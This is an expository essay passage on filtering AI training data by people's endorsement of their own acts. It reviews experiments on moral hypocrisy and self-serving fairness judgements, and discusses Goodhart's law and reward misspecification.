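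A developer can instead give the system a better account of how people err, though the prospects for this are mixed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a similar worst case. But it also reports experiments with several biases in different environments, in which the reward error consistently fell as the model came closer to real behaviour. A system could discount Dana's 650 euros, but only after someone had measured roughly how much people overestimate their own work.

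Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues propose stating an upper limit on how far each person's conduct falls short of the best. The system then rules out any reward function under which someone would exceed her limit. With enough varied conduct, it can recover the right set of reward functions even if nobody in the data behaves well. But the limits must not be too strict. If a developer treats Dana's approval as proof that her split was nearly ideal, he may rule out the reward function that represents what she really values.

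### Keeping the acts that people disown

An endorsement filter loses information when it deletes disowned acts. Once it removes Tom's lie, the remaining data don't show whether people condemned such lies or never told any. A developer could instead keep the 170 rejected acts in the example and label them as conduct to avoid. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues cite earlier work in which failed demonstrations reduced ambiguity about people's goals.

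A system that has both approvals and disapprovals can estimate how often people endorse each kind of act, so it no longer has to treat common acts as good ones. In the office with 70 uneven and 30 even splits, people approve of 80 per cent of the uneven splits and 95 per cent of the even ones. If the system chose the option with the higher rate, it would always split evenly, even though most people don't. This is a large improvement over maximising the reward inferred from approved acts alone, but it depends on people endorsing the decent option more often. If they endorsed 98 per cent of the uneven splits, the same system would always take more than half.

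Keeping the rejected acts also makes better use of scrupulous people's judgments. In the earlier example, the scrupulous woman supplies 40 of the 45 disowned acts but only 39 per cent of the endorsed ones. However, scruples can be misplaced, and 35 of the 170 rejected acts in the table are good. A system that avoided everything people disowned would therefore avoid some good conduct too. It would take machine-learning experiments to find out whether real models learn better with negative examples.

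### Keeping only the strongest approvals

A cautious developer might ask people how strongly they approve of each act and keep only those with the highest ratings. This invites the problem described by Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised it.

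*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* the goal and *ξ* the discrepancy between them. Here *M* would be the strength of a person's approval, *G* how good the act really was, and *ξ* everything else that affects approval, including self-interest. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. For example, if *G* and *ξ* are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an act whose approval is two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. High approval therefore overstates how good an act was, but a stricter approval threshold still selects better acts on average.

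If extreme discrepancies are much more common, so that *ξ* follows a power law with a thicker tail than *G*'s, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. The most emphatic approvals would then come mainly from people with an exceptional need to justify themselves, and within that group stronger approval would go with worse conduct. A seven-point rating scale can't produce such extremes, since nobody can rate an act above seven, but many self-justifying people could still choose the top rating.

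A second set of invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose people strongly approve of 30 per cent of their good acts, 40 per cent of their rationalizable vices and 1 per cent of their crude vices. Perhaps someone who splits a bonus evenly thinks little of it, while Dana feels she has something to defend. Keeping only strong approvals leaves 210 good acts, 80 rationalizable vices and one crude vice, and the share of rationalizable vice rises from 20 to 27 per cent. If people instead strongly approved of 50 per cent of their good acts and 20 per cent of their rationalizable vices, the share would fall to 10 per cent. A stricter threshold therefore helps only if doubts weaken people's approval of their rationalizable vices.

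*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways a measure can fail, as distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the measure matches the goal imperfectly, as in the case with normally distributed errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this form is the easiest to correct because one can use Bayes' rule. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, approval might track decency well for everyday conduct but badly for the acts people defend most fiercely.

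Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Careful people might describe their acts in more detail and approve of them more firmly, and a system could learn to give detailed accounts of itself without learning to be careful. In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure. If contributors earn money for every act that passes the filter, they have a reason to approve of everything.

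### Assumptions that could fail

The share formula is exact for any set of acts and verdicts, but the worked examples assume that everyone endorses all acts of a kind at the same rate. Real acts of the same kind differ, and if people more readily approve of keeping 550 euros than of keeping 900, the filter leaves milder versions of the vice even when its share hardly changes. The filter could instead leave more serious versions if a larger gain gave people a stronger motive to find an excuse. Dividing acts into finer kinds would reveal either pattern, though each kind would then contain fewer examples.

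The examples also assume that the filter doesn't change how people behave. People who know they will be asked to endorse their acts may behave better to avoid embarrassment, which would improve the data before any filtering. They might also leave out their worst acts, or do something doubtful only after preparing an excuse. A developer who measured endorsement rates in one office and introduced the filter in another could find different rates there.

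A real model also doesn't necessarily reproduce the shares in its training data. It may generalise from honest conduct in one area to another, or pick up a habit of self-justification that is more widespread than the wrongs themselves. The arithmetic can't predict which of these a given model will do. The same arithmetic applies to outside raters if their endorsement rates replace the rates at which people endorse their own conduct, but only experiments can show how much the two differ.

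## Experiments comparing judgements of one's own act and another's

To measure how far self-endorsement departs from third-party rating, researchers need ratings of the same act from the person who did it and from people who only watched. Psychologists usually set up a situation in which participants can act selfishly. A participant learns that she will do one of two tasks, one pleasant and one tedious, and that a stranger will do the other. She can assign the tasks as she likes or leave it to chance. Most people take the pleasant task. They then rate how fairly they acted, while other participants watch someone else make the same choice and rate how fairly that person acted.

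Psychologists call it moral hypocrisy when the people who took the pleasant task rate the choice as fairer than the onlookers do. They also use the term for professing a standard and not keeping to it, which the earliest of these experiments examined.

### Batson's coin flips

C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, and his colleagues asked 20 people in a 1997 experiment to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another person. One task was easy and earned a raffle ticket for a 30-dollar prize, while the other was boring and earned nothing. Participants could flip a coin before deciding, and half of them did. Nine of the ten who flipped gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't. A fair coin would favour the person flipping it at least nine times out of ten in only about one such experiment in a hundred, so some of those who flipped almost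 certainly ignored the result.

In these experiments, people who flipped the coin felt less guilty about their decision, and rated it as more moral, than people who took the better task without flipping. About five of the ten should have won the flip fairly, and the difference might have arisen because they had no reason to feel guilty. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) tested this explanation and found no support for it.

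Taking the better task after losing the flip requires ignoring a plain fact, as Tom's lie about the bonus does, so on Kunda's account of motivated reasoning it should be hard to excuse. But flipping the coin seems to have helped people feel fair even when they ignored the result. A filter based on self-endorsement might therefore keep some acts that look like crude vices, provided the person first carried out a fair procedure, even without abiding by it.

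Batson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways people might manage this. They might misperceive what they had done, for instance by confusing which side of the coin meant what, or they might avoid comparing it with their standards. Labelling the coin clearly ruled out the confusion but didn't produce a fair result. The result was fair when people were made self-aware, so that they compared their behaviour with their standards. But when nothing had brought moral standards to mind before the choice, self-aware people instead adjusted their standards to fit their behaviour and acted less morally. A developer who prompts people to examine themselves only after the act might get the same result.

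Batson concluded in *Moral masquerades* (2008) that his group had found little evidence of people wanting to be moral and considerable evidence of moral hypocrisy. It is less clear whether the hypocrites believe they are being fair. *Moral Hypocrisy* treats them as deceiving themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies with 256 people in total, in which participants were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide a payment only if they could fudge the result. This suggests they knew they were being unfair. If so, some approvals in a filter's data would be lies rather than rationalizations. Questioning people privately might reduce the lies, but the filter would treat both kinds of approval alike.

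### The same choice seen from both sides

In a 2007 experiment with 76 participants, the Northeastern University psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno compared people's ratings of their own selfish choice with ratings of a stranger's. The easy task was a ten-minute survey and photo hunt, and the hard one was 45 minutes of logic puzzles and mental rotation. About 88 per cent of participants gave themselves the easy task without using the random procedure on offer (Northeastern University, 2007). According to a journalist's account of the research (Jones, 2011), they rated their own choice at about 4 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3 for a stranger who did the same.

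The pair repeated the comparison in 2008, and the journalist Sharon Begley gives the figures in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. Of 94 people, 87 took the easy task, looking for hidden images in a photo, and left a stranger the maths and logic problems. On a scale from 1 ("extremely unfairly") to 7 ("extremely fairly"), they rated their own conduct 4.5 on average, while the average rating for a stranger who made the same choice was 3.1.

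The published accounts of this study disagree about who did the rating. Begley writes that the same people rated their own choice and then a stranger's. Northeastern University (2008) describes separate groups, and it is probably more reliable because it is the researchers' own institution. Using separate groups avoids the pressure someone may feel to excuse a stranger after excusing herself. But if each person gave only one rating, the study could not show, as Begley claims, that every selfish participant was more lenient to himself than to the other person.

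A gap of 1.4 points is large on a seven-point scale, but the selfish participants' rating of 4.5 is only half a point above the middle. On average they rated their conduct neither clearly fair nor unfair, whereas the onlookers rated it unfair.

### What happens when people are too busy to make excuses

In another part of the 2008 study, participants had to keep a string of seven digits in mind while they judged the choice. Under this mental load, people who had taken the easy task now judged themselves as harshly as they judged a stranger. Valdesolo and DeSteno infer that people react to their own unfairness at first and need some thought to excuse it. Valdesolo told Live Science that, given time, "we construct arguments about why what we did wasn't that bad".

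This result weakens the hope that careful reflection will make self-endorsement more reliable. Eric Schwitzgebel responded to the study in a blog post, *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008). He suspected that moral reflection sometimes improves conduct and sometimes only entrenches excuses, and he had become unsure which effect was more common. If a developer gives people time to consider whether they really endorse an act, they may use it to find reasons to endorse the act.

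*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), which reports three studies with university students in China, complicates the finding. In the first study, 150 students rated how acceptable various wrongs were when they imagined committing them and when someone else committed them. Students who had only an easy string to remember, such as 3333333, rated their own wrongs about 0.5 points more acceptable than other people's. For those who had to remember a harder string, such as f594jn8, the gap was only 0.03 points. It was 1.0 points in a third group, who had first done a tiring exercise in naming the colours of printed words while ignoring their meanings. So distraction and fatigue had opposite effects, although both are supposed to hinder careful thought.

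The second study, with 208 students, also varied their mood. After neutral pictures, a hard string again removed the gap. After violent or frightening pictures, the gap was 0.99 points with an easy string and rose to 1.24 with a hard one. People who have just wronged someone are often upset, so distracting them might make their judgements of themselves more biased.

These figures should be treated with caution because the students judged imagined acts rather than anything they had done. The effects are also surprisingly large for such a mild distraction. In the first study, students with the hard string rated its interference with their reading at only 2.9 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for the easy string, yet the two groups' gaps differed by about one and a half standard deviations.

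The third study tested Batson's question again with a better method. Of 211 students, 157 asked for a random draw to assign the tasks. The researchers had rigged the draw to give everyone the maths problems, so anyone who reported getting the picture game had cheated. A hard string reduced cheating when students were in a neutral mood but not when they were in a bad one. The students didn't rate their own fairness, so the study can't show how many of the cheaters would have endorsed what they did.

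### A larger replication

The 2007 experiment is best known for also finding that people excused members of their own group as readily as themselves, even when the researchers had just invented the group. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) repeated the experiment online with 610 people, eight times the original number. Researchers preregister a study by committing to a method and an analysis before collecting data, which leaves them less freedom to choose a flattering result afterwards.

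After participants guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, the researchers randomly labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". Participants talked in online groups of four, then learned that either they or another participant would assign the tasks. These were eight minutes of spotting differences between pictures and 20 minutes of hard logic problems. According to *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, by the Association for Psychological Science (APS), the study did not reproduce the original pattern, and people generally thought members of the other group had assigned the tasks as fairly as they had themselves. Only those who identified strongly with their own group favoured its members.

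A second experiment used real political groups, with 606 Americans split about equally between Democrats and Republicans. Participants judged a political opponent's choice of task as less fair than the same choice by a member of their own party, regardless of how strongly they identified with their party. This favouritism matters when choosing outside raters, which a later section discusses.

The result for the invented groups counts against a general self-serving gap. If people always excused themselves more than others, they should have rated themselves as fairer than a member of the other group, and a gap of a full point should have been easy to detect with 610 participants. FORRT's replication atlas, which records whether psychological findings hold up when other researchers repeat the studies, lists this replication as failed.

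The setting also differed in ways that might have weakened the bias. The hard task took 12 minutes longer than the easy one, compared with 35 minutes longer in 2007, so taking the easy task did the other person less harm. Participants had just chatted with others, whereas the original subjects dealt with an anonymous second party. The replication repeated the group experiment of 2007, so it did not test the effect of mental load that Valdesolo and DeSteno reported in 2008.

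The result that APS describes excludes participants who took the hard task themselves, whom Robertson and colleagues called altruists. Including them could make people seem hypocritical when they are not. Suppose that four fifths of people take the easy task and rate their conduct 4, as onlookers would, and the remaining fifth take the hard task and rate theirs 6.5. The average self-rating is then 4.5, half a point above onlookers' rating of the selfish choice. But excluding the altruists means that the selfish choosers are no longer a random sample, while the onlookers still are. The more people take the hard task, the less alike the two groups become.

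### People who describe themselves as moral

Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Being good to look good*, tested whether people who care about morality judge themselves as strictly as they judge others. The question matters to a developer who hopes to avoid self-serving bias by collecting examples only from such people. The researchers suspected that some people describe themselves as moral partly to look good, and that those people would condemn others while judging themselves leniently.

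In their best test, which used real choices, 301 Americans recruited online first said how important traits such as fairness and generosity were to their sense of who they were, and how much they cared about status. Then 201 of them divided ten dollars with a stranger, either keeping eight or splitting it evenly. Sixty-nine kept eight. The other 100 participants, who received a fixed three dollars, judged both choices. The people who had kept eight dollars judged that choice more leniently than these onlookers did.

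People who attached more importance to being moral were somewhat more likely to split the money evenly. They also judged an uneven split more harshly as onlookers, especially if they cared about status. But among people who had kept eight dollars themselves, those who attached more importance to being moral judged their own choice no more harshly than the others judged theirs, though this estimate is based on 69 people and is imprecise. Under the selection model, recruiting people who care more about being moral would reduce the number of selfish acts in the data, but might not reduce how often the remaining ones were endorsed.

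Differing standards could explain the gap in this experiment more simply than self-serving bias. Two thirds of the people dividing the money split it evenly, so those who kept eight were a minority who may have seen nothing wrong with doing so. The onlookers presumably included many people who would have split evenly. The two groups would then disagree without anyone relaxing a standard for their own benefit. This concern applies less to Valdesolo and DeSteno's studies, where about nine in ten people made the selfish choice. The cause hardly matters for an endorsement filter, because it relies on the judgement of the people who did the act, and they approve of it more than others do under either explanation.

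Dong and colleagues also asked 198 people in the Netherlands, mostly students, to judge how much they or a co-worker were to blame for imagined wrongs at work, such as telling a friend about a confidential project. Among people who were attentive to others' approval, those more sensitive to injustice blamed the co-worker more. The researchers also report that these people were more lenient towards themselves, but the figures don't support this, because sensitivity to injustice was almost unrelated to self-blame in this group.

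The largest part of the work draws on a 2004 survey of 34,323 people in 25 European countries, but it has the least bearing on judgements of one's own acts, because nobody in the survey rated an act of their own. Respondents said how wrong acts such as exaggerating an insurance claim were, and how often they had committed them in the past five years. People who valued kindness and tolerance judged these acts more harshly and admitted to fewer of them. They may have answered honestly and lived by their standards, or they may have hidden their lapses from the interviewer.

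### From fairness ratings to a filter

These experiments compare average ratings, whereas a filter either keeps or rejects each act. The same gap can therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on where the developer sets the threshold. As an illustration, we can use the 2008 averages and assume that individual ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A filter that keeps acts rated 4.5 or higher would then keep about 50 per cent of the selfish choices when the choosers rate themselves, and about 18 per cent when onlookers rate them.

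Outside raters do much better on that measure, but 87 of the 94 decisions were selfish to begin with. If the filter keeps 95 per cent of the other seven, selfish choices would fall from 93 per cent of the data to 87 per cent with self-endorsement and to 70 per cent with outside ratings. Because nearly everyone chose selfishly, a system that copied the filtered data would still take the easy task most of the time, even with outside ratings.

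The studies also do not show which judgement is correct. People under mental load came to agree with the onlookers, which is some reason to trust the onlookers. But Dong and colleagues' results suggest that concern for reputation makes some onlookers harsher, so part of the gap may come from people judging others too harshly rather than judging themselves too leniently.

All of these acts were also very small. The harm to the stranger was about half an hour of boredom, or a few dollars. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, participants had only a 5 per cent chance of being paid at all, so keeping eight dollars instead of five was worth 15 cents on average. The experimenters also presented the selfish option as permissible, which gave participants an excuse that Dana didn't have. And taking the easier of two tasks may be too trivial to threaten anyone's self-image much. *Hypocritical blame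 is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, an experiment on people who condemn others for harming someone for gain, acknowledges that a controlled laboratory task lacks the passion and social importance of everyday hypocrisy.

Participants gave their ratings within minutes of the act. If a developer collected endorsements weeks later, people would have had time to forget the unflattering details, but also to regret what they did. The experiments don't show whether forgetting or regret would influence their endorsements more.

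The other person was usually a stranger, too. Weiss and Burgmer (2021) question how common moral hypocrisy is, noting that people often cooperate spontaneously and go to great lengths for those close to them. Dana has to work with Ravi again, which might make her stricter with herself than a student who will never meet the person left with the logic problems. It might also give her more reason to convince herself that she treated him well.

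## Experiments in which principles move with interest or with the verdict

A developer who doesn't trust people's ratings of their own acts could ask them to endorse principles instead. If someone else worked out who did what, a filter that applied the principle of equal pay for equal work would reject Dana's split. Such a filter depends on people keeping their principles when they excuse an act. Bandura expected that they would, but dissonance theory gives reason to doubt it. Psychologists and economists have tested how firmly people keep to a standard of fairness when they could gain by bending it.

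### Pay for unequal work

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an early test by the psychologists Messick and Sentis. In 1979 they told some people that they had worked ten hours at a task and another person seven, and told others the reverse. The seven-hour worker had received $25, and participants said how much the ten-hour worker should get. Participants told they had worked ten hours named $35.24 on average, while those told they had worked seven named $30.29.

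At the seven-hour worker's hourly rate, ten hours would earn 35.71 dollars, so the people who had worked longer came within 50 cents of equal hourly pay. The people who had worked less came almost exactly halfway between equal hourly pay and 25 dollars for each worker. Perhaps half favoured each rule, or perhaps most compromised. Both rules are respectable, so a developer who examined only the principle someone endorsed would see nothing wrong with it, and could detect the bias only by comparing people in different positions.

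### One accident seen from two sides

For *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the file of a real Texas accident case. A motorcyclist was seeking 100,000 dollars from a driver who had hit him. The driver admitted drinking earlier that day, but the evidence conflicted on whether it had impaired him. No witness had seen the collision, and the motorcyclist might have been careless too. Under Texas law he would get nothing if he was more at fault than the driver.

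The researchers randomly assigned each student the role of motorcyclist or driver. The students then guessed how much a judge had awarded and named a fair settlement "from the vantage point of a neutral third party". Stark and Milyavsky (2019) give the results in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, which reports their own later version of the experiment. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, the motorcyclists' guesses were $14,527 higher than the drivers', and the settlements they named as fair were $17,709 higher.

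Both sides had read the same file and been assigned their roles at random, so the two groups should have agreed on average if they had judged the evidence alone. We can therefore see the bias without knowing what the case was really worth. The students had also been asked to take a neutral point of view, but this evidently didn't make them impartial.

The students could have been bluffing, since they were about to negotiate with each other, but a small bonus for guessing the award accurately gave them a reason to be honest. Stark and Milyavsky also cite an experiment in which offering 100 euros for an accurate prediction did not reduce a similar bias. Researchers can't pay people for accuracy about fairness, because there is no correct figure. Still, the students' memories suggest that they believed what they said. After the negotiation they recalled more arguments for their own side than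 for the other, and they expected a judge to find their own side's arguments better.

The disagreement was costly because pairs who failed to settle quickly lost money to legal fees. Babcock and colleagues later ran the same case with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. Among the 26 pairs who negotiated without an attempt to reduce the bias, the gap in predicted awards was $21,783. Across the whole experiment, the gap averaged $6,562 in pairs who settled and $41,800 in the ten who didn't. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, by Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), reports that simulated strikes also lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of fairness were more biased.

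### Learning one's role after reading the file

These correlations don't prove that the bias prevented agreement, because stubborn people might both hold biased views and refuse to settle. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues therefore varied when participants learned their role. One group learned it before reading the file. The other learned it only after reading the file, predicting the award and naming a fair settlement. Both groups negotiated for real money, at one dollar for every 10,000 dollars in the case.

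People who learned their role after reading were more likely to settle and did so faster, according to the summary of the experiment in *Fair Shares* (Konow, 2000). Their estimates were also closer together, which is unsurprising because they made them before they had a side. The settlements are more informative, because by then these people had as much to gain from a one-sided view as everyone else, yet they still found it easier to agree. They seem to have largely kept the estimates they made without a stake, at least for the half hour of bargaining.

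Lecture notes by the economist Autor (2006), *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, set out the hypothesis behind the design, which is that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) likewise conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. On this account, Dana goes wrong while she is thinking about who did the work, before she judges what is fair. If she had assessed both people's work before she knew who would divide the bonus, she might have found it hard to justify 650 euros to herself later.

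The evidence for this has weakened. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role before reading again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in 1995. A Bayesian analysis, which compared the credibility of different effect sizes given the new data, favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, partly because the difference was in the same direction. They also found that the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role. That fits the original explanation, but a mediation analysis of a small and uncertain effect can't add much confidence that the effect exists. It seems reasonable to expect some benefit from asking people before they know their position, but not to count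 on a large one.

### Fairness is easier to bend than a forecast

Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the file, with all sums raised by half for inflation, to 468 students at twelve American law schools. The students acted as lawyers for one side rather than as the parties themselves. Half of them first listed the weaknesses of their client's case, an attempt to reduce bias that a later section covers. Among the other half, lawyers for the motorcyclist predicted an award 8,172 dollars higher than lawyers for the driver did, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The motorcyclist's lawyers put a fair settlement at about 55,500 dollars and the driver's lawyers at about 39,100, a highly significant difference of 16,351 dollars.

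The students' forecasts could be checked against the judge's decision, and those who came closest won gift cards, but no such check could show that their idea of fairness was wrong. The difference fits Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning, since fewer facts constrain a judgement about fairness. An endorsement filter relies on people's judgements of whether an act was all right, which are much more like judgements about fairness than forecasts of a judge's decision.

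Stark and Milyavsky also changed the fairness question, dropping the neutral third party and asking students what they themselves would consider fair. The gap was 0.49 standard deviations, about the same as the 0.53 found in 1993. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but this comparison gives no evidence that the earlier appeal to neutrality had reduced the gap much.

Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about preferring firm answers to ambiguity showed larger gaps. A score one standard deviation higher went with a gap about 6,000 dollars larger, averaged over the prediction and the fair settlement, although the statistical evidence for this was modest. Only about 11 per cent of the students scored low enough that the researchers found no significant bias in their judgements of fairness. Students in later years of law school were no less biased than beginners.

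Accepting a client was enough to shift these students' view of what was fair, even though they had no accident of their own to excuse. A rater who identifies with the person she is judging may therefore be less neutral than her lack of a financial stake suggests.

### Dividing the money and then advising strangers

The lawsuit does not show whether people change their principles, because both sides may agree that a careless driver should pay and disagree only about how careless this driver was. Konow's own experiment comes closer to isolating the principle because he made the facts plain.

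Konow had pairs of students prepare letters for mailing, then let one member of each pair, the "dictator", divide the money they had earned together. In the most relevant version, each student had prepared ten letters, but Konow credited the dictator with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other student with 25 to 45 cents. He told the dictators that the difference was arbitrary and did not reflect the quantity or quality of anyone's work.

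Konow expected impartial people to follow what he calls the accountability principle. It says that people should earn in proportion to what they can control, such as the number of letters, and that differences they can't control shouldn't count. If *h* is a person's fair share, then

*h* = (her letters / all letters) × total earnings.

He tested this with dictators who received a fixed fee to divide money between two strangers. Of the 24 dictators, 21 split it equally when the strangers had done equal work at unequal rates. This is strong agreement on the principle, at least among students with no money at stake.

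For a dictator who shares in the money, Konow adds two kinds of discomfort. Let *y* be what she takes and *b* what she believes it is fair to take. In simplified notation, she chooses both to make

*v*(*y*) − *D*(*y* − *b*) − *C*(*b* − *h*)

as large as possible. Here *v* is the value of the money, and *D* is the discomfort of taking more than she thinks fair. *C* is the cost of believing something other than what she would honestly think if she had no stake, including the effort of finding arguments for it. Both costs rise faster the further she goes. A dictator who feels some of each will therefore usually cheat a little on both, taking more than she believes is fair and believing she deserves more than she does.

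To measure *b*, Konow gave the 36 dictators who had divided their own earnings an unannounced second task, in which they split money between two strangers, one of whom had the same favourable rate they had just had. They could no longer gain anything, so he took their choice as a sign of what they had come to believe was fair. The honest share was 50 per cent in both tasks. Dictators who had been unfair in the first task took an average of 73 per cent for themselves, then gave 59 per cent to the stranger in their old position.

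By Konow's classification, 31 of the 36 behaved as his theory predicted. Fourteen of those were fair throughout. The other 17 took extra for themselves, and about 12 of them also favoured the stranger in their old position, while the other five treated the strangers equally. One dictator explained, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason." This comment suggests that people may adjust their beliefs about the facts along with the principle, even when the experimenter has just told them the facts.

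The numbers are small, and the result has another possible explanation. The experimenter knew who had made each decision, so some dictators may have repeated their first split to look consistent. On the other hand, almost a quarter of the unfair dictators said they doubted that the other person existed. Someone with that excuse could take everything without changing her view of fairness, so her self-deception would not show up in the second task. Konow thinks his method underestimates self-deception for this and other reasons.

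The unfair dictators who favoured that stranger resemble Schwitzgebel and Ellis's newsstand customer when she excuses the man in the café. If Konow is right, third-party raters with no stake in the case in front of them can still pass along a self-serving standard, provided they once had a stake in a similar case.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Principles can also shift when nobody has anything to gain. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which professional philosophers see two moral dilemmas affects their judgments. In Switch, a person diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. Many philosophers distinguish the two by the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means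 to an end than as a side effect.

Of the philosophers who read the Push-type case first, 73 per cent rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 54 per cent of those who read Switch first. When they were then asked about the doctrine, 46 per cent of the first group accepted it, compared with 62 per cent of the second. Many of them seem to have judged the cases and then chosen the principle that suited their verdicts.

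Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the effect on verdicts again in a larger 2015 study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Across both groups, 45 per cent rated Push and Switch alike when Push came first, compared with 24 per cent when Switch came first. Specialists in ethics did no better than other philosophers. When the researchers included a variant in which the victim falls through a trapdoor, the share of specialists who rated the cases alike fell from 56 to 26 per cent. This was a larger shift than among other philosophers, although the difference could have been due to chance.

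Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over each case, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Wording influenced the philosophers' choices too. In disaster scenarios, 79 per cent of them preferred a gamble to a certain outcome when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32 per cent did when equivalent options were worded in terms of lives saved.

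The effect on principles did not replicate. This time 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of the double effect after reading Push or the trapdoor case first, and 59 per cent after reading Switch first. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it was in the opposite direction to the earlier one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the new questionnaire contained different cases and only 66 philosophers were in a condition close to the original. They did find that the cases people read influenced a different principle. Among philosophers who had read the trapdoor case, 32 per cent said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. So verdicts seem to influence principles sometimes, but much less reliably than the order of cases influences verdicts.

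The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood have objected that someone who judges the second case differently may have learned something from the first. Schwitzgebel replied that experts were unlikely to learn much from cases they already knew, and that the question about the doctrine came after both cases. His second point is now much weaker, because the answers to that question are the ones that did not change in 2015. Horne and Livengood also note that order affects what people see, and people don't stop trusting their eyes because of it. Schwitzgebel accepts this and thinks that what matters is how large and common the effects are.

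Regina Rini objected instead that philosophers with settled views on a famous dilemma should just remember them, so those who changed their answers may never have had a settled view. The 2015 study included a question about whether participants' views were stable, partly to meet this objection. Rini replied that professionals may not like to call their own opinions unstable, and that a fair test would include only people who rely on these intuitions in their work.

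In a preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of misleading framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, the framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but not significantly so, and only one of the five framings clearly affected them by itself. Expertise may protect people against some irrelevant influences, though Horvath and Wiegmann think nobody can tell in advance which ones.

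None of the philosophers had pushed anyone or stood to profit from either answer, so these studies don't demonstrate self-serving bias. They bear on Dana only if her interest shapes her verdict on the split and her verdict then shapes her principle. The lawsuit experiments support the first step fairly well, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Konow's dictator study is the best evidence that both steps can happen in the same person.

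### Asking people to endorse principles

A filter could ask people to endorse a principle and then keep the acts that conform to it. Suppose two people who worked ten and seven hours share 60 dollars. If the ten-hour worker divides the money, she applies the hourly rule and keeps 35.29 dollars. If the seven-hour worker divides it, he prefers equal shares and keeps 30 dollars, because the hourly rule would give him only 24.71. Each sincerely endorses a reasonable principle and acts on it, so the filter keeps both acts. A system trained on many such pairs could learn to apply whichever rule favours the person dividing the money. This filter would disguise the bias more thoroughly than a filter on single acts, because the developer would also have a respectable principle on file for every example.

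The developer could instead apply one principle to everyone, chosen by majority vote. But the result may depend on how many contributors worked long hours, and on the order of cases in the questionnaire. With the 2012 percentages, philosophers would have rejected the doctrine of the double effect after one order of cases and accepted it after the other, though with the 2015 percentages they would have accepted it after both. Randomising the order would stop one sequence from biasing the whole vote, but it wouldn't make any individual's answer more stable.

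People's interests are harder to randomise. The 1995 experiment suggests that it is best to ask people about a principle before they know how it will affect them, but outside a laboratory they often know already. For example, someone who usually works late can guess which overtime rule will suit her.

Even if Dana had endorsed a principle in advance, that would not settle what happens to her 650 euros, because she could still misjudge the effort, much as the two sides in the lawsuit misjudged the evidence. Someone else has to decide whether her act fits the principle. That person needs to know who did the work, and ideally has never kept the larger share of a bonus after equal work, since most of Konow's unfair dictators later favoured a stranger in the position they had just held.

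## Experiments in which people behave worse when an excuse is available

An endorsement filter can only let through wrongs that people commit, so it matters which wrongs those are. The experiments described so far mostly gave people a chance to be selfish and then asked for their judgement. In another kind, economists keep the selfish gain the same, add an excuse for taking it, and count how many more people take it. If people do wrong mainly when they have an excuse, they can justify most of the wrongs in the raw data, and a filter based on their approval will remove few of them.

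### The dictator game with a hidden payoff

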